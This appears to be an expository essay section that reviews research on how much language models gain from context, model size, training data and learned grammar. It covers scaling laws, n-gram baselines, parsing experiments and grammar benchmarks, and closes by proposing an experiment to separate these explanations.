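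If the benefit of a token falls as 1/d, where d is its distance back, distant tokens can still add a lot in total. The total benefit between two distances is proportional to the natural logarithm of their ratio, so the tokens from 10 to 100 back contribute ln(100/10) ≈ 2.3, and those from 100 to 1,000 back also contribute 2.3. The second range has ten times as many tokens, and each helps about a tenth as much.

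Barenholtz scrambled the text only during testing, so some of the measured benefit may come from the models' unfamiliarity with scrambled text. The controls can't rule this out because they used random sequences, which have no good order to destroy. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each kind of damage would take much more compute.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, found that most individual predictions don't need distant text. They took documents of up to about 7,000 tokens and selected words that a model predicted correctly and confidently. They hid the text before each word and revealed it a little at a time, starting with the nearest, until the model got the word right again. For 75 to 80 per cent of the words, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The results were similar for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

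The result doesn't mean that a single sentence is enough context, because 96 tokens is four or five newspaper sentences and the shortest context in the test was 32 tokens. The selection also left out words that the models couldn't predict even with the whole document. Vakilian and colleagues found that it often took more context to reproduce all of a model's probabilities, not just its first choice.

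The two studies are compatible. Barenholtz averaged over all predictions, and a small average benefit from distant text can come from a few words that depend on it heavily. Those words may be the ones people care about. Someone who asks a model for a figure on page 3 of a contract needs that figure to be right, however well the model predicts the easy words around it.

### A parser without a grammar

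A model may be able to predict words without working out the structure of a sentence. Gaddy, Stern and Klein (2018), in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?*, removed context from a parser, which had to produce that structure. Like the 2019 parser that Jurafsky and Martin describe, their parser had no grammar and chose a tree by scoring possible phrases. It computed the scores from the vectors of an LSTM that processed the whole sentence in both directions.

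They also trained versions whose input was only a window of words around the two ends of each possible phrase. The score combines precision and recall on *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

| Version of the parser | Score |
|---|---|
| LSTM with the whole sentence | 92.22 |
| LSTM with a window of size three at each end | 89.92 |
| Simpler network with the same windows | 83.39 |

Removing most of the sentence from the LSTM's input lowered the parser's score by 2.3 points. Replacing the LSTM with a network that took in all the words of a window at once lowered the score by another 6.5 points, even though this network had the same words and Gaddy and colleagues tried several sizes of it. In this experiment, how a network processed the context affected the score nearly three times as much as whether it had the rest of the sentence.

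Both the distant words and their order helped. A parser given shuffled distant words did better than one given none, but worse than one given the intact sentence. Some of the gain came from words more than ten positions away.

Grammar rules make neighbouring decisions agree, which this parser seems to have no means of doing. In a context-free grammar, a phrase's label restricts what the larger phrase around it can be. The neural parser scored each phrase separately, so Gaddy and colleagues tested whether the vector for a phrase already contained the label of the larger one. A small network trained on these vectors predicted the larger phrase's label correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best guess from the phrase's own label. They also let the parser accept or reject each phrase without requiring the result to be a tree. It scored 92.20, and 94.5 per cent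 of its outputs were still valid trees.

So the LSTM had learned much of what grammar rules provide, along with how to use the rest of the sentence. Because it learned both from the Penn Treebank, whose trees linguists had designed, the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn the same structure from plain text.

### Bigger models with the same context

Context might matter less than the sheer size of the models and the amount of text behind them. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and found that the loss followed simple formulas called scaling laws. For a model trained on plenty of text,

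loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and positions. Take a model with 1.5 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion:

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁶)^0.076 ≈ 3.89, so perplexity ≈ e^3.89 ≈ 49

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30, so perplexity ≈ e^2.30 ≈ 10

With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, making a language model a thousand times larger reduces its uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about 49 equally likely choices to about 10.

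A similar formula gives the loss of a large model trained on a limited amount of text, where D is the number of tokens:

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

With context length again held constant, going from 100 million to 1 billion tokens reduces the loss from 3.50 to 2.82 and the perplexity from about 33 to 17.

Tripling a model from 500 million to 1.5 billion parameters reduces perplexity from 12.2 to 10.0, or 18 per cent, whereas O'Connor and Andreas got about 4 per cent from tripling the context. This comparison is rough. The models and texts were different, and the first 256 tokens of context are much more useful than the next 512, so the ratio of 18 to 4 doesn't hold in general. But for someone in 2020 with a good model, tripling its size would probably have improved predictions of ordinary text more than tripling its context.

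The formulas can't hold forever, because they would eventually give a loss of zero, and the next word can't always be predicted. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses a now-common form in which only the part of the loss above a fixed minimum shrinks as computation grows. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds approximate power laws in new training runs of ordinary left-to-right models.

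Larger models make better use of a context of the same length, so the gains from size and data don't show that context is secondary. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from each additional stretch of text, and predictions improved steadily with model size at every position except the first. A model predicting the first token has no context, so the best it can do is learn how often documents begin with each word, which doesn't take many parameters.

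Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) find in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* that the amount of training text determines the best context length, so a longer context can make a model worse if it is trained on too little text. IBM's richest parsing models had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models success on practical tasks as a function of both training computation and the length of the prompt. According to Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, the formula multiplies a term for computation by a term for context, with a penalty if the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Suppose that more computation raises the first term from 0.4 to 0.8, and more context raises the second from 0.5 to 1:

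| | Less context | More context |
|---|---|---|
| Less computation | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| More computation | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

Either change alone adds 0.2, but both together add 0.6. The extra 0.2 comes from combining computation and context, so there is no correct way to divide the whole improvement between them.

The choice of training text may matter more than it appears from these numbers. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how well a model's loss on one collection of text predicts its loss on another. The relationship between the two losses depended on the training text, but hardly at all on the model's size, design or context length, which ranged from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens. A longer context can still lower both losses, but unlike a change of training text, it apparently doesn't affect which kinds of text a model is comparatively good at.

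### Five trillion tokens without generalising

If a long context and a vast amount of text were enough, a big enough n-gram model should work well too. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built the largest one so far by indexing 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary n-gram models fix n in advance, usually at five or less. This one finds the longest stretch at the end of the current text that also occurs in its collection, and counts what came next there.

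Suppose the text so far is "Bill saw the man with the". If the whole string never occurs in the collection, the program drops "Bill" and searches again. It might find "saw the man with the" four times, followed by "gun" three times and by "hat" once. It then gives "gun" a probability of 3/4, "hat" a probability of 1/4 and "telescope" a probability of zero. An earlier sentence about Bill buying a telescope makes no difference, because the matched text doesn't extend back that far. The program also can't use sentences in the collection about men with binoculars.

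To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens and removed documents that overlapped too much with the test text. Their program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the program found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than three-quarters of the time. But half of its matches were six tokens or shorter, although it had access to everything earlier in the document.

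More text would lengthen the matches only slowly. If about ten words could plausibly come next at each point, finding a match one word longer takes about ten times as much text. At that rate, going from 360 billion tokens to 5 trillion would add little more than one word to the length of a match.

The program is best at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that have already begun, and bad at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on who or what the text is about. Its zero probabilities make its perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues mixed its probabilities with those of a neural model. This reduced perplexity by up to 73 per cent compared with the neural model alone, which shows that exact matches contain a lot of information that the neural models did not capture. But the program still needed a neural model where there was no exact match.

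An earlier experiment at Google comes closer to separating the effect of context from that of the ability to generalise. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) compares LSTMs with smoothed n-gram counts when both have only the last few words. Smoothing is a standard correction that gives unseen word combinations some probability.

| | Short context (n up to 5) | Long context (n about 13) |
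|---|---|---|
| Smoothed counts | About as good as the LSTM | No better than with a short context |
| LSTM | No significant advantage over counts | Nearly as good as an LSTM with unlimited context |

Only the LSTM with a long context did much better. With a short context, its ability to generalise hardly helped, because the counts already covered most of what could be learned from four words. Extra words didn't help the counts, because nearly every longer sequence was new. The long context was 13 words, which is shorter than an average newspaper sentence, so the improvement didn't come from using whole paragraphs.

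### Tests of learned grammar

Language models might also succeed because they have learned the grammar that people failed to write down. The simplest test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The boys with the telescope leave" and "The boys with the telescope leaves". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Comparing such similar sentences largely avoids the problem Katzir raised about probability.

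Alex Warstadt and colleagues published a test set called BLiMP in 2020, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 contrasts. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A 5-gram model scored about 61 per cent, an LSTM about 70, GPT-2 about 81, and people 89. Every model was given only the sentence being scored, so GPT-2's lead can't have come from surrounding text. But a model may still choose "leave" because the word often appears with "boys", without using any rule of agreement.

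In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues ruled out most such help by replacing the content words with random words of the same part of speech and form, which made the sentences as meaningless as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Their Italian LSTM's accuracy on agreement fell from about 92 to 86 per cent, and Italian speakers' accuracy fell by about the same amount, from 94 or 95 to 88. The network must have learned something about agreement that didn't depend on meaning, although the test can't show whether it had learned the rest of Italian grammar.

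Other researchers look for sentence structure in a model's vectors. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) trained a simple program to convert vectors from Google's language model BERT into distances between words in a parse tree. The program recovered about 80 per cent of the links. Joining each word to its neighbour recovered 49 per cent, and using vectors from a network with random weights recovered about 60 per cent, so most of the structure came from BERT's training. This result shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that BERT uses it to predict words. To test whether it does, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) altered the part of BERT's vectors that indicated whether a word was inside a relative clause. BERT's predictions of singular and plural verbs changed, so it was using the information.

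Real text mixes grammar with knowledge of the world, so some experiments use artificial grammars, where the researchers know every rule and the words mean nothing. In his MIT lecture *Towards a Learning Theory of Grammars*, Mitropolsky (2025) describes training tiny transformers on such grammars. He and his colleagues guessed that a model would master the simpler parts of a grammar first, as children seem to, but it learned all the parts in parallel.

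The mathematics suggests why this is possible. A model's total error on a grammar is the sum of its errors on the grammar's parts, so training can reduce all of them at once. If the starting symbol can contain itself, the sum has to be divided by 1 − R, where R is the average number of new starting symbols that each one produces. One of the lecture's examples generates balanced brackets:

- S → S S, with probability 0.3
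- S → ( S ), with probability 0.3
- S → nothing, with probability 0.4

Here R = 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.9, and dividing by 0.1 multiplies the errors by ten. A string of brackets uses S ten times on average, so a small error in handling S counts each time. These experiments can prove that a transformer is able to learn nested structure from strings alone, without any world knowledge, but they can't show how a large model learned English.

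Experiments with small amounts of real text tell us more about what the extra data adds. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues compared models of one type trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. Most of the grammatical information they tested for appeared with 10 to 100 million words, about as much as a child hears. Common-sense knowledge and the ability to do practical tasks required billions of words. The BabyLM contest, first held in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, and its organisers reported that the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions. The winners went through the same text many times, which no child does, so their success doesn't show that children learn in the same way. But it weakens Katzir's objection that the models need far more language than any child hears, at least for the grammar that such tests cover.

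If models need only 100 million words to learn most basic grammar, they must learn mostly other things from the next trillion. These presumably include rare words and constructions, and facts about the world, such as that people use telescopes to see things but don't use beards that way.

Learning a grammar from text is also different from applying a written one. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a randomly generated context-free grammar in the prompt and asked eight models whether the grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 meaningless symbols. Guessing would again score 50 per cent. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4 per cent. All eight fell to around chance as the grammars approached 500 rules.

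The task is easy for an ordinary parser. The standard method takes roughly G × L³ steps for a grammar with G rules and a string of L symbols, or

500 × 50³ = 62.5 million steps

which takes a computer about a second at most. The language models often described a correct method and then abandoned it. As the strings got longer, their reasoning at first got longer too, but it soon began to shrink, and the models whose reasoning Petty and colleagues could inspect switched from building trees to guessing.

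Petty and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, and current models are far stronger. A model that can run code could also write a CKY parser and use that. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. But they do show that a model can have all the necessary information in its context and be unable to use it, and that it can be fluent in English without being good at applying a list of rules. Whatever grammar these models have learned, they probably don't use it the way XIP used its 60,000 rules.

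### Separating the explanations

The evidence favors Roux's claim that context is what matters over the idea that scale works by itself. Extra parameters didn't help with the first token, and the LSTM in the Google experiment had no real advantage over counting until it had more than a few words to work with. But if "context" means access to more surrounding text, the claim is wrong, or at least incomplete. Infini-gram had access to whole documents but could seldom use more than a few words, and Gaddy and colleagues' simpler network did much worse than the LSTM with the same words.

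A language model's advantage probably comes more from what it has learned about which words, facts and events go together than from the grammar it has learned. Much of that knowledge applies within a single sentence. The models also learn a good deal of grammar, but the largest hand-written grammars already had plenty and mainly lacked a way to choose between analyses.

I find... 

A text that breaks off after those two words gives a system very little context, and more training can only teach it which words often follow them. If the writer has been reviewing a telescope, "the image" is more likely to come next, but only a system that has learned from other text what people say about telescopes can predict this. The explanations are therefore compatible, because a model has to learn from data how to use its context.

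To attribute an improvement, Qiu recommends holding everything else fixed and varying one resource at a time. For the question of why hand-written grammars stalled, the most useful comparison would keep the grammar itself fixed. The English Resource Grammar would produce its analyses of each sentence, and a neural network of constant size would choose among them. Researchers would vary the network's training and the text it could use:

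| | The sentence alone | The sentence and everything before it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on marked analyses | A | B |
| First trained on billions of words of plain text | C | D |

If B did much better than A, Roux would be right that the grammars mainly lacked context. If C did much better than A, and D hardly improved on C, the grammars mainly lacked what a system can learn from large amounts of text. If B was no better than A but D was much better than C, the network would need to learn from large amounts of text before it could use the wider context. Running the same four versions with networks of different sizes would separate the effect of size from that of data.

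Work on a different kind of parser already gives part of the answer. Kitaev and Klein improved their parser by adding a language model's word representations. This improvement resembles the step from A to C, and it required no text from outside the sentence. None of the experiments described here measures B and D.
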